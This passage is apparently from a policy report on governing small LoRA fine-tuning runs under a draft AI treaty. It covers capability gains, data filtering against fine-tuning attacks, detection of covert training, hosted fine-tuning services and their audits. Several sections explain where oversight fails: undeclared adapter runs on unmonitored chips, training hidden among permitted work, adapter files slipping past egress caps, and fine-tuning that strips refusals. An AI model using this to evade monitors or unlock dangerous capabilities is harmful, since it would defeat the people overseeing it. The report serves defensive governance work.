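| Minerva | Easier mathematics and science | About 5 | 10% | About 40 |

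The largest gain relative to compute came from a run that gave the model very little new material. The model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and the model then trained on the correct ones. Minerva, by contrast, is a version of Google's PaLM model further trained on 118 GB of scientific papers. It gained more on the hardest tests but needed far more compute. These results fit the idea that eliciting abilities a model already has takes much less compute than teaching it new ones, though two cases can't establish a rule.

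The figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took the scores from other researchers' papers and sometimes had to compare models from different families. They don't have high confidence in any single estimate, but they think the estimates together show the typical size of the benefit. Most of the improvements they studied had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as pretraining.

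Compute-equivalent gain also doesn't distinguish between the three effects. A high value can mean that fine-tuning helped a lot or that extra pretraining barely helps on that test. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. Fine-tuning that removes refusals could even have an infinite gain without teaching the model anything, because a larger model with the same safety training may refuse just as often, in which case no amount of extra pretraining would match the effect.

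The measure also doesn't work for tasks that the base model can't do at all, because there is no starting score to compare against. For example, Davidson and colleagues give no figure for a system that planned and ran chemistry experiments with laboratory robots. An entirely new dangerous ability would be equally hard to measure.

### Eliciting: the $9 reasoning model

The best-known example of cheaply eliciting existing capabilities is Tina, a family of LoRA reasoning models whose best version cost about $9. Wang and colleagues started from a small model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason by imitating a much larger one, and the $9 doesn't include the cost of that earlier training.

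The average score on six tests of mathematics and science rose from 41.2% to 50.6%. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, the model answered 13 of 30 questions correctly, up from 7.

Most of this gain seems to be luck. The reported score is the highest of the 17 saved versions, which averaged 46.0%. The version fifty steps before the best one solved 8 of the AIME problems, and the version fifty steps after it solved only 6. The starting model's score was also low by chance. Its average on the six tests rose to about 44.5% when the three smallest tests were repeated ten times. The typical gain from this run was therefore less than two points.

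Wang and colleagues ran the same repeated tests on another Tina model. With a seventh test added, it averaged 48.3%, compared with 45.8% for the starting model. They consider the variation too small to affect their conclusions. The improvement is real and took very little money, but it is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

They suggest that LoRA quickly learns the form of a good solution while leaving the model's knowledge mostly intact. In an experiment that supports this, they trained a version with rewards only for features such as layout and visible reasoning steps, not for correct answers. Its best average was 50.6%, compared with 49.5% for the version that was also rewarded for correct answers. It took longer to reach that average, and both figures are the best of many noisy scores. Still, the model can't have learned much mathematics from a reward that contains no information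 about which answers are right.

The small amount of feedback in the best run supports the same conclusion. The model wrote 14,400 answers and received two marks for each, one for accuracy and one for format. If each mark was pass or fail, the run supplied at most 28,800 bits of feedback, or less than 4 kilobytes. That is enough to change how a model approaches a problem but far too little to contain the content of a mathematics course.

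Other research mostly supports the view that training of this kind elicits existing skill. The adapter with 13 trained parameters, for example, improved mathematics scores though it had almost no room to store facts. Rathi and Radford take the same view of post-training in general and cite more than a dozen earlier papers in support. Much longer reinforcement learning might still build new skills by combining old ones, and a few hundred steps on a small model are a poor test of that.

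### Teaching: models that never saw the subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, directly tested whether fine-tuning can teach a model dangerous knowledge. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on text with most material related to biological weapons removed, then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning.

The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two entries from a list of about 6,200 technical terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Every model was trained on a total of 550 billion tokens, so training on the filtered data repeated some of the remaining text.

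O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The public version is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% and three other models could answer almost a third of the questions without seeing the question text. After the researchers removed those questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one scored 35.4%. Guessing would score 25%.

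In a harder version, where the model evaluates each answer without access to the alternatives, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%. On tests of other subjects, the two models were within a point of each other on average.

The filter might have removed exam-style questions along with the biology, leaving the filtered model with less practice at answering them. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the filtered model and an unfiltered one on 36 million tokens of other multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points on WMDP-Bio, so the gap between them stayed the same. If the filtered model had only lacked practice with the format, this training would have narrowed the gap, so the result is good evidence that it lacked the knowledge.

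For the attack, the researchers fine-tuned their models on about 24,000 scientific papers on the filtered subjects. They trained on the papers twice, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. Two of the runs used LoRA and two used full fine-tuning. By the usual formulas, a full run took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and a LoRA run about 8 × 10¹⁸. Either kind of run used around 0.03% to 0.04% of the pretraining compute and took roughly 17 hours on two H200 chips.

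O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted the attack for its full length. The experiment therefore gives a minimum for the fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge, at least with this data and these settings. The reported results are averages over the four runs, so it isn't clear whether LoRA taught the models less than full fine-tuning did.

The study compared filtering with circuit breaking, a defence that leaves the knowledge in the pretraining data and then uses LoRA adapters to train the model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't affect the filtered models' scores. The articles can't have taught the circuit-broken model the missing biology, so it must have had the knowledge all along.

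Rathi and Radford found something similar with medicine, which they used as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects. They report that filtering was ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading method for making a trained model forget.

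All of these models are small, and a biological attack would require more than knowing facts. O'Brien and colleagues stopped improving their unfiltered model once it reached 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio, and they warn that a better attack might recover more knowledge. Their results show how hard it is to teach a weak model facts it lacks. OpenAI fine-tuned much stronger models in biology and cyber security for its worst-case study of gpt-oss.

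### Whether small runs can create frontier capability

One argument that small fine-tuning runs can't add dangerous capabilities is that they can teach only a limited amount of new material. An adapter can store only so much information, and LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning at learning a large body of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on 305 million tokens of specialist papers wasn't enough to add such capabilities, even though half of the runs used full fine-tuning.

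Good training data is also scarce. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more. They think data would be the bottleneck. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous material would probably take even more expertise. That figure may overstate the obstacle, because the documents were published papers and much of the money presumably paid for experts to select them and write questions.

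Reinforcement learning doesn't need written examples, but it needs a reliable way to grade answers. A program can check mathematics and code, and it can often check whether an attack on a practice computer worked. Checking answers to many biology questions requires an expert or a laboratory. Small runs may therefore be better at eliciting cyber skills than biology skills.

A developer can also train on answers from a stronger model. Orca, a model with 13 billion weights, learned from explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 for 2.5% of the pretraining compute. But this method can't improve the strongest existing model, because it needs a better one to imitate. It can spread a capability from a company's private model to an open-weight one without creating anything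 new at the frontier. (Orca's fine-tuning took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the draft treaty's reporting threshold.)

The opposing argument is that a small run can make a model dangerous without creating a new capability. Pistillo and Villalobos cite two studies of models' inner workings, which found that fine-tuning mostly adjusts mechanisms a model already has. This is reassuring if the base model is weak. But if it is strong and its developer pretrained it on most of the public scientific literature, a small run may bring out a dangerous skill it already has. Several large developers say they filter harmful material from their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

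A user can also supply missing facts without training the model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with passages in the prompt. The passage provides some of the information needed to answer, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could read it without the model's help. The danger is greater if the model can combine many passages into a plan that the user couldn't have made alone, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

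Small improvements can also add up. Letting Minerva answer each problem many times and choosing the most common answer raised its compute-equivalent gain on the harder tests from over 67 to over 2,000, with no further training. Testing the fine-tuned model without this voting step would not show that increase.

The two cases are largely compatible because they assume different base models. On this evidence, a small run is unlikely to make a model dangerous if it lacks the relevant knowledge, but it could make a dangerous skill much easier to use in a model that already has most of that skill. The remaining disagreement is about how much current open-weight models know and how much of a real attack depends on unpublished knowledge, and measuring the fine-tuning run can't settle either question.

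### What FLOP can predict

A run's FLOP count limits how much it can teach a model. The LoRA run in the earlier worked example used about 10¹⁸ FLOP to train on 30 million tokens, which hold roughly 4 megabytes of information at one bit per token. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on ten times as many tokens failed to restore the missing biology, so a run of this size is unlikely to teach a model a whole field from scratch.

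This limit is much less useful at the thresholds regulators have proposed. Under the draft treaty, a LoRA run on a 70-billion-parameter model needs no report until it has processed tens of billions of tokens. The papers used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack totaled only about 150 million tokens, not counting repetition. Someone teaching a model a narrow subject would probably run out of good documents long before the treaty required a report.

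For unlocking and eliciting, the size of the run predicts very little about the result, and more compute can make it worse. In the repeated tests, one Tina model averaged 45.8% before fine-tuning, 48.3% after 1,000 steps and 36.5% after 2,500. A regulator who ranked the two fine-tuned versions by training FLOP would rank the weaker one higher.

The compute used to pretrain the base model is a better guide to what a small fine-tuning run might bring out than the run's own compute, but only if the pretraining data covered the subject. When Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens out of the pretraining data, their largest model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Two models pretrained with the same compute can therefore differ greatly in one field.

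A fixed limit on fine-tuning will also allow people to add more capabilities as base models improve. Davidson and colleagues note that many improvements work only once a model is large enough, so a run that achieves nothing on one open-weight model may succeed on its successor with the same data and roughly the same compute.

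## Whether inspectors can detect adapter training on chips

A limit on fine-tuning works only if inspectors can find the runs that break it. Adapter training is hard to find because most of it needs so few chips that it can happen outside any monitored data centre. Adapter training inside a monitored data centre is also hard to identify, because it resembles ordinary use of a model more closely than full fine-tuning does.

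### Chips that nobody monitors

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring for any group of chips with more than 16 times the speed or memory of an H100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. The drafters chose this size to fit their limits on training. With 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for reporting, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the general ban.

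The ban on post-training starts at 10²³ FLOP, however, which the same chips would reach in 73 days. An undeclared adapter run on chips that the treaty leaves unmonitored could therefore break the reporting rule in about a week and eventually the ban as well. Ordinary adapter runs are far smaller. The LoRA run in the worked example took 40 minutes on one H100, so a single chip could complete about 13,000 of them in a year. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit may have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, but a run on one H100 would still be below it.

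The treaty's memory limit also restricts LoRA less than full fine-tuning. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory. Ignoring the memory needed for intermediate results, that is enough to fully fine-tune a model of about 107 billion weights at 12 bytes per weight, or one of about 640 billion using LoRA with 16-bit frozen weights.

Small clusters are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think states could easily locate data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, is more cautious about power records. It estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, a load indistinguishable from that of other large electricity users. At the same rate, 16 chips would draw about as much as two electric cars charging at home.

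The monitored size might also have to shrink over time. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below two after two years to give the same protection. The treaty restricts AI research partly to prevent this.

### How training differs from inference

In a monitored data centre, inspectors can measure the chips while they work. Inference consists of forward passes, while training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and optimizer step. The two passes keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, but the optimizer step mostly moves numbers to and from memory, so the chip's power draw usually dips briefly. Memory use rises at the start of a training run, when the software allocates space for gradients and the optimizer's running averages, and then levels off. If several machines share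 the run, they exchange gradients at every step.

LoRA training goes through the same cycle, but most of these signs are weaker. The table gives rough figures for a model with 8 billion weights.

| Sign of training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token, compared with inference | 3 times | 2 times |
| Memory for weights, gradients and running averages | 96 GB | 16.5 GB |
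| Data the optimizer handles at each step | 96 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Gradients to exchange at each step | 16 GB | 0.09 GB |

The model's weights take up 16 GB during inference. LoRA adds only half a gigabyte, plus the intermediate results that any training has to store. The number of operations changes least. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training must use about three times as much energy per token as inference. That is true of full fine-tuning, but for LoRA the ratio is only about two. An inspector can use either ratio directly only if they know how many tokens the chip processed.

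### Tests of classifiers

Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise these patterns. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 25 tasks unrelated to AI and 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Of these, 170 were of ordinary LoRA training.

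Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, on models it hadn't seen. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%. The classifier still reached about 95% when the researchers kept only one measurement in 256, so the method may not need expensive equipment.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and utilisation, taken once a second. (Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty.) The data covered 1,404 runs, including 42 ordinary LoRA runs, on nine types of chip. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It needed patterns over time because 101 of 286 inference setups had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training.

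Both headline figures pool LoRA with other kinds of training, so they don't show how well the classifiers recognise LoRA alone. In both studies, the classifiers caught deliberately disguised adapter runs less often than disguised full fine-tuning. Rahman and Tajdari had their best results on training spread over several chips, where the traffic between chips provides extra evidence. Many adapter runs need only one chip, so they produce no such traffic.

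Even a small error rate produces many false alarms in a large data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of samples that weren't training. If ten chips out of 10,000 were training secretly, one round of measurements would flag about ten chips correctly and 306 by mistake. Repeated measurements help if the mistakes are random, but some permitted work may resemble training every time. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers to recordings from his own equipment. One labelled every sample of a model reading prompts as training, while the other mislabelled only 2.4% of them.

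Inspectors also need measurements they can trust. The operator's software handles the chip's own readings and could falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari's method needs tamper-resistant hardware. An external probe avoids that problem, but inspectors have to install one on each chip and guard it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence that a chip is in use when neither the chip nor the computer around it can be trusted. A single meter for the whole building would be simpler but is a poor way to find adapters. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses simulations to test detection of one dominant training run and treats fine-tuning as part of the background.

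### Comparing chips with declared work

Inspectors could instead require the operator to declare everything its chips do and investigate anything else. Kimpson tested this on one H200. He recorded the current it drew during declared work (inference and idling) and fitted a model to those recordings alone. The resulting monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training. It also caught all 188 scored episodes of training that he had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

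The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and did less than half an hour of inference. The true rate during inference could be as high as six false alarms per chip per hour. Kimpson also used only one model, with 168 million weights, and tested ordinary LoRA runs but not the disguised kind that earlier classifiers had missed most often.

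An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. It went off during work unrelated to AI, and during a run that computed weight updates and then discarded them, which a weight-update definition wouldn't count as training. Inspectors would have to ask the operator to explain each alarm. They would also have to supervise the recordings used to fit the monitor, because if those contain training, the monitor can stop detecting it.

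The draft treaty allows training runs below 10²² FLOP without approval, so many data centres would include adapter training in their declared work. A monitor that accepts a permitted adapter run may also accept a forbidden one, because the chip goes through the same cycle in both.

### Re-running samples of the work

Inspectors can check what a declared job did by repeating part of it. The operator logs the code, data, weights and random seed for every job, along with the results, and gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the log so that it can't alter entries later. The inspectors then choose entries at random and re-run them on chips they trust. The results should match, apart from small rounding differences. If a fraction $f$ of the entries are false and the inspectors check $n$ of them, their chance of finding at least one false entry is

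$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With 1% of entries false, 300 checks give a 95% chance.

Adapter runs suit this method well. To repeat a few steps from the middle of a run, an inspector needs a saved copy of everything the optimizer had changed by then. For the 8-billion-weight model, that is up to half a gigabyte with LoRA and nearly 100 GB with full fine-tuning, so an operator can save many more copies of a LoRA run in the same space. The inspector can also calculate the FLOP from the model's size and the number of tokens, which are both in the log. The log includes the training examples too, so the inspector can check whether a small run teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or to comply with them. However, the method makes confidentiality harder to protect, because the inspectors' chips have to process the operator's data and weights.

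Re-running inference can also expose an adapter whose training the inspectors missed. If a company secretly loads one into a declared model, some of the model's answers will differ from those the declared weights produce. This works only while the adapter is in use on monitored chips and changes the answers the inspectors sample.

Re-running logged jobs can't reveal work that never entered the log. A record of the chip's power draw might limit how much unlogged work was possible, because every operation uses energy. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies greatly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured costs from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule on an Nvidia A100, depending mainly on the number format. They calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that a power record can't rule out, as a share of what the chip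 could do at full speed in the declared format. With power alone, that was 1.16 in the worst case. (It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format.)

When inspectors can also re-run the declared work and impose the strictest conditions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, the share falls to 5.9%. This makes large runs much easier to police, but 5.9% of an A100's daily capacity is still about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than the whole LoRA run in the worked example. Across 1,000 such chips, the unexplained computation could reach the treaty's reporting threshold in about six days. These estimates are deliberately high, so an operator might not be able to hide that much in practice.

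### Records of what leaves a cluster

A model trained in a monitored data centre has to leave it before anyone can use it elsewhere. Inspectors could therefore record outgoing traffic, or cap its volume so that a full set of weights would take too long to send. The cap is much less useful against adapters because they are so much smaller. The 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 GB, but its rank-16 adapter takes up 88 MB, about as much data as 22 million tokens of ordinary text. The 13-parameter adapter that improved a model's mathematics takes up no more data than half a line of text.

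Records of outgoing data are more useful when inspectors combine them with re-running. Inspectors can log everything that leaves the data centre with a recording device they control, and the operator then has to show which declared job produced it. The operator could not do this for an adapter file unless its training was declared. But if the inspectors check equal-sized pieces at random, they would need about 34,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding an 88 MB file hidden in a terabyte of traffic. An adapter that stays in the data centre never appears in these records.

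Traffic between machines inside the cluster has the same weakness. The draft treaty treats separate machines as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second. At that speed, sending one set of gradients takes about five seconds for full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-weight model, but about 0.03 seconds for the adapter. Scher and Thiergart proposed slow links between groups of chips as an obstacle to large training runs, but such links would hardly hinder LoRA. The treaty's definition of a cluster also covers chips networked to work together at any speed, but inspectors would need evidence other than link speed that the chips were working together.

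### Which adapter runs a treaty could verify

Under a treaty, inspectors could verify declared adapter runs of any size in monitored data centres by re-running samples, confirming the FLOP count and examining the data. This would take few resources and would suit companies that want to show they are following the rules.

Inspectors would also have a fair chance of detecting an undeclared run above the reporting threshold in such a data centre. On 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about seven hours, which is long enough to take many measurements and investigate an alarm. However, the evidence comes from single chips and machines with up to eight chips, and it is weakest where permitted adapter training could hide the undeclared run.

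Physical measurements don't help inspectors detect training on unmonitored chips. To find a run between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP there, a state would have to rely on chip sales records, whistleblowers and inspections prompted by a tip, all of which the treaty provides for. A run that occupies 16 H100s for a week or more at least lasts long enough for someone to notice it.

The draft treaty allows smaller runs, so inspectors don't need to detect them. They would need to under a stricter treaty that banned removing a model's refusals, but a run that takes two minutes on one privately owned chip would leave them almost nothing to find.

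## Fine-tuning services run by model developers

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer sends examples and the company trains the customised model on its own machines. The company therefore knows that training is taking place without having to infer it from a chip's power draw. A duty on such companies to check what they train would cover even the small adapter runs that inspectors have almost no chance of finding from outside. The value of this duty depends on how much fine-tuning goes through these services and on whether customers can take the result away.

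### A hosted run from start to finish

To open an account, the customer gives the company a name and a means of payment, and the company can ask for more, such as proof that an organisation exists. On most services, the customer then uploads a file of examples and chooses a base model and a few settings. The company can screen the file before training and test the finished model before releasing it to the customer. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said it would screen training data with its moderation tool and a second filter based on GPT-4.

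After training, the customer sends prompts to the tuned model over the internet. The company usually serves many customers' adapters from one frozen base model, and it can log the prompts and answers for as long as its contracts allow.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* describes a fine-tuning service of the same name, with four basic commands that generate answers from the model, compute gradients for a batch of examples, update the adapter's weights, and save the current state. The customer's own program controls the order of the commands. In reinforcement learning, that program collects the model's answers, scores them on the customer's computer, and sends them back for training.

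This makes screening harder. The company may have no complete dataset to examine at the start, because the program can choose each batch after seeing the results of the last one. In reinforcement learning, the company also receives the result of the scoring without the code that produced it. But the adapter changes only when the customer sends the update command, so a log of those commands is an exact record of the weight updates on Tinker's machines.

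### What the main services offer

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it stopped accepting jobs on May 7, 2026 from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 from those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which it scheduled for October 23, 2026 for GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. The notice doesn't give a reason for the closure. The newest tunable models listed in OpenAI's *Pricing* date from April 2025, so customers can't use the service to fine-tune GPT-5 or GPT-6 models.

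Anthropic offered fine-tuning through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's most compact model, was the only Claude model customers could tune there. In June 2026 it was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and customers could tune it in only one region.

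Even that entry was out of date. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that the model entered legacy status in that region on March 10, 2026, and that AWS withdrew it there on September 10. AWS doesn't allow new fine-tuning jobs on legacy models, and by the end of September this rule had closed every Llama model on the June list to new jobs. Unless AWS has added others since, only Amazon's own models remain on that list.

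Google Cloud tunes Gemini models with adapters of size 1, 2, 4 or 8, on up to 10 million text examples. According to a customer's forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, its newest models could not be tuned this way in the spring of 2026. The customer's product ran on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down in June, and the customer could find no tunable Gemini 3 model to replace it. Google may have added one since. Google Cloud also offers LoRA and full fine-tuning for open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 (*Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*).

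Tinker has been adding models while the others withdraw them. In late 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed about two dozen, ranging from 4 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Most are open-weight models from other companies, including two from OpenAI. Thinking Machines also offers its own 975-billion-parameter model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's full weights are on Hugging Face and that the company is focusing on customisation rather than trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks.

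The table applies late-2026 list prices to the earlier worked example, a run on 30 million tokens.

| Service and model | Price per million training tokens | Price of 30 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | $25.00 | $750 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 nano | $1.50 | $45 |
| Tinker, Kimi K3.1 Pro | $32.00 | $960 |
| Tinker, Inkling | $5.61 | $168 |
| Tinker, gpt-oss-120b | $0.74 | $22 |
| Tinker, Qwen3-8B | $0.44 | $13 |

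At these prices, cost won't deter anyone from a small run, but the runs that would have to be reported under the draft treaty are much more expensive. At Tinker's list prices, a LoRA run of 10²² FLOP would cost about $140,000 on Qwen3-8B and about $770,000 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the company could find such a run in its billing records.

A company that charges by the token already counts the tokens and knows how many parameters each one uses, so it can estimate the FLOP with one multiplication. The estimate needs some care because Tinker, for example, charges the training price for some forward passes that involve no training, and because long texts take more arithmetic per token.

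### Whether these services are the right place to check

The case for checking customisation at these services rests on four claims. Only the developer has the weights, so anyone who wants a customised version must use its service. The developer sees the training examples, which distinguish a run that removes refusals from one that restores them. It keeps records that an authority can examine. The tuned model stays on the developer's machines, where the developer can monitor its use and switch it off.

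The claim that only the developer holds a model's weights is broadly true of GPT-4.1 and Gemini, although a cloud company may also hold a copy, as Amazon did with Claude. It is false for open-weight models. If Tinker turned a customer away, the customer could download gpt-oss-120b and train it on rented chips.

However, hosted services have some control over who can fine-tune the largest open-weight models, because these models are hard to train without a lot of hardware. Inkling's weights take up nearly 2 terabytes at 16 bits, so just holding them in memory requires 25 H100s, or about seven with 4-bit compression. Few individuals have that many chips or the skill to train across them. Screening at Tinker would stop some of the people who can't do the work themselves, but not a well-equipped group.

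Services also differ in whether customers can download their tuned models. OpenAI's customers can use theirs only through its servers, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* notes, while Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, lets customers download any checkpoint they have saved. Once a customer has the adapter and a public copy of the base model, the company can't monitor or withdraw the tuned model. Tinker retired all its Llama models in June 2026, but customers could keep using any Llama adapters they had downloaded. OpenAI's customers lose access to a tuned model when OpenAI retires its base model.

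A customer can save a model's answers and train an open-weight model on them, which transfers some of what the first model learned even if its weights never leave the developer's servers. This takes many queries, which the developer could notice in its logs.

The company receives the training examples, but that doesn't mean it is free to read them. Tinker's publicly named customers include the investment firm Bridgewater, which trained a model to pick out useful financial news, and Lightning Rod Labs, which used patient notes. Customers like these have good reason to demand contracts that limit who may see their data and how long the company may keep it.

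Such limits seem to have commercial value, since OpenAI halves the price of using a tuned o4-mini for customers who agree to share data. An automated filter may be compatible with strict privacy terms, but passing a suspicious dataset to an employee or a regulator may not be. Manual review can also be slow. At one minute per example, a person would need 19 years without a break to read the largest text dataset that Google accepts.

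The records are the most promising part of the case because the company already knows the base model, the data, the settings and the number of updates. But unless the company can prove that the records are complete and accurate, an authority that examines them has to trust that they are.

### Screening and auditing

Harmful fine-tuning jobs have passed providers' screens, so filtering the data isn't enough. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests a more thorough check, in which a language model acts as an auditor with access to the training data and to the model before and after fine-tuning. The auditor can read the training examples, query both versions of the model and compare their answers. It then gives the job a risk score.

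The evaluation covered eight published attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models, in more than 1,400 audits. With its best set of tools, and a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless jobs, the auditor caught 56.2% of the harmful ones, while basic content moderation of the data had caught none. But five harmless models are a small sample of what customers train, so the false-alarm rate in practice could be quite different.

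Even a 1% false-positive rate would be a burden on a large service. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See*, customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models with OpenAI's service. If 200 of 200,000 jobs were harmful, the auditor would catch about 112 of them, miss 88 and wrongly flag about 2,000 others, so only about one in twenty flagged jobs would be harmful. A company could have people review the flagged jobs, but it couldn't reasonably cancel them all.

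Screening doesn't have to be perfect if the company also uses a defence during training. In tests by Lee and colleagues, freezing a model's lower layers preserved most refusals when 5% of the training examples were harmful, but few when 15% were. Filtering out two-thirds of the harmful examples could therefore turn a failing defence into one that mostly works. Nobody seems to have tested the combination against an attacker who knows about both parts, and such an attacker would choose examples that the filter doesn't recognise.

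When the audit has to happen also depends on the service. A company that keeps the model on its own service can audit it at any time and switch it off later. If customers can download checkpoints, the audit has to come before the download. On Tinker, it would have to start even earlier, because customers can sample from the model while it is still being trained.

### Proving to an outsider what a run did

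A regulator may want evidence of what a company trained, while the company wants to keep its weights secret and its customers want to keep their data private. A **zero-knowledge proof** could in principle satisfy all three. This cryptographic method lets one party convince another that a calculation was correct without revealing the inputs.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes VeriLoRA as the first system to prove a complete LoRA training step, including the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. VeriLoRA handles models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes about 250 seconds per step on an A100.

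In the worked example, training on 30,000 examples in batches of 32 takes 938 steps. At 250 seconds per step, the proofs would take about 65 hours on one A100, while the training would take about three and a half hours for a 13-billion-parameter model at 40% of peak speed. The proofs would thus take nearly 20 times as long as the training, and longer still if the 250-second figure is for smaller batches. A company could accept that for a single suspicious job, but hardly for every customer.

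Proofs of this kind also use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while chips train models with rounded fractions. The system therefore has to convert the model first, so it proves a slightly different calculation from the one an ordinary training run performs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this difference unacceptable for verifying training. It seems less serious for a small adapter, because the company could run the converted calculation and deploy the resulting adapter. The regulator would then have a proof about the adapter that customers use.

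Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a different system for pretraining, in which the developer publishes cryptographic fingerprints of intermediate results during the run and later proves a random selection of them. They estimate that the system would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working demonstration is about three years away. The system would not transfer easily to hosted adapters, because one of its safeguards against invented records is a device that observes traffic between machines, and an adapter run on a single machine produces no such traffic. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, and the latter make up about three-quarters of Tinker's list.

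AFTUNE, the system presented in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, relies on **secure hardware** instead. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner alter it, and that can sign a statement about which program it ran. These protected areas are too small to hold the training of a large model, so AFTUNE uses them only to check pieces of the run afterwards:

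1. The company publishes a fingerprint of the base model.
2. It trains on its ordinary chips. The software divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps, and saves the numbers that pass between blocks.
3. It sends the customer fingerprints of those numbers during the run, so that it can't change them later.
4. The customer chooses blocks at random after the run.
5. The protected processor recalculates each chosen block, compares the result with the saved numbers and reports only whether they match, apart from small rounding differences.

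Neighbouring blocks share the numbers at their boundary, so the checks form a chain from the base model to the finished one. The weights never leave the company. This removes an obstacle to the re-running method for inspecting data centres, which requires the operator to expose its weights to the inspectors' chips.

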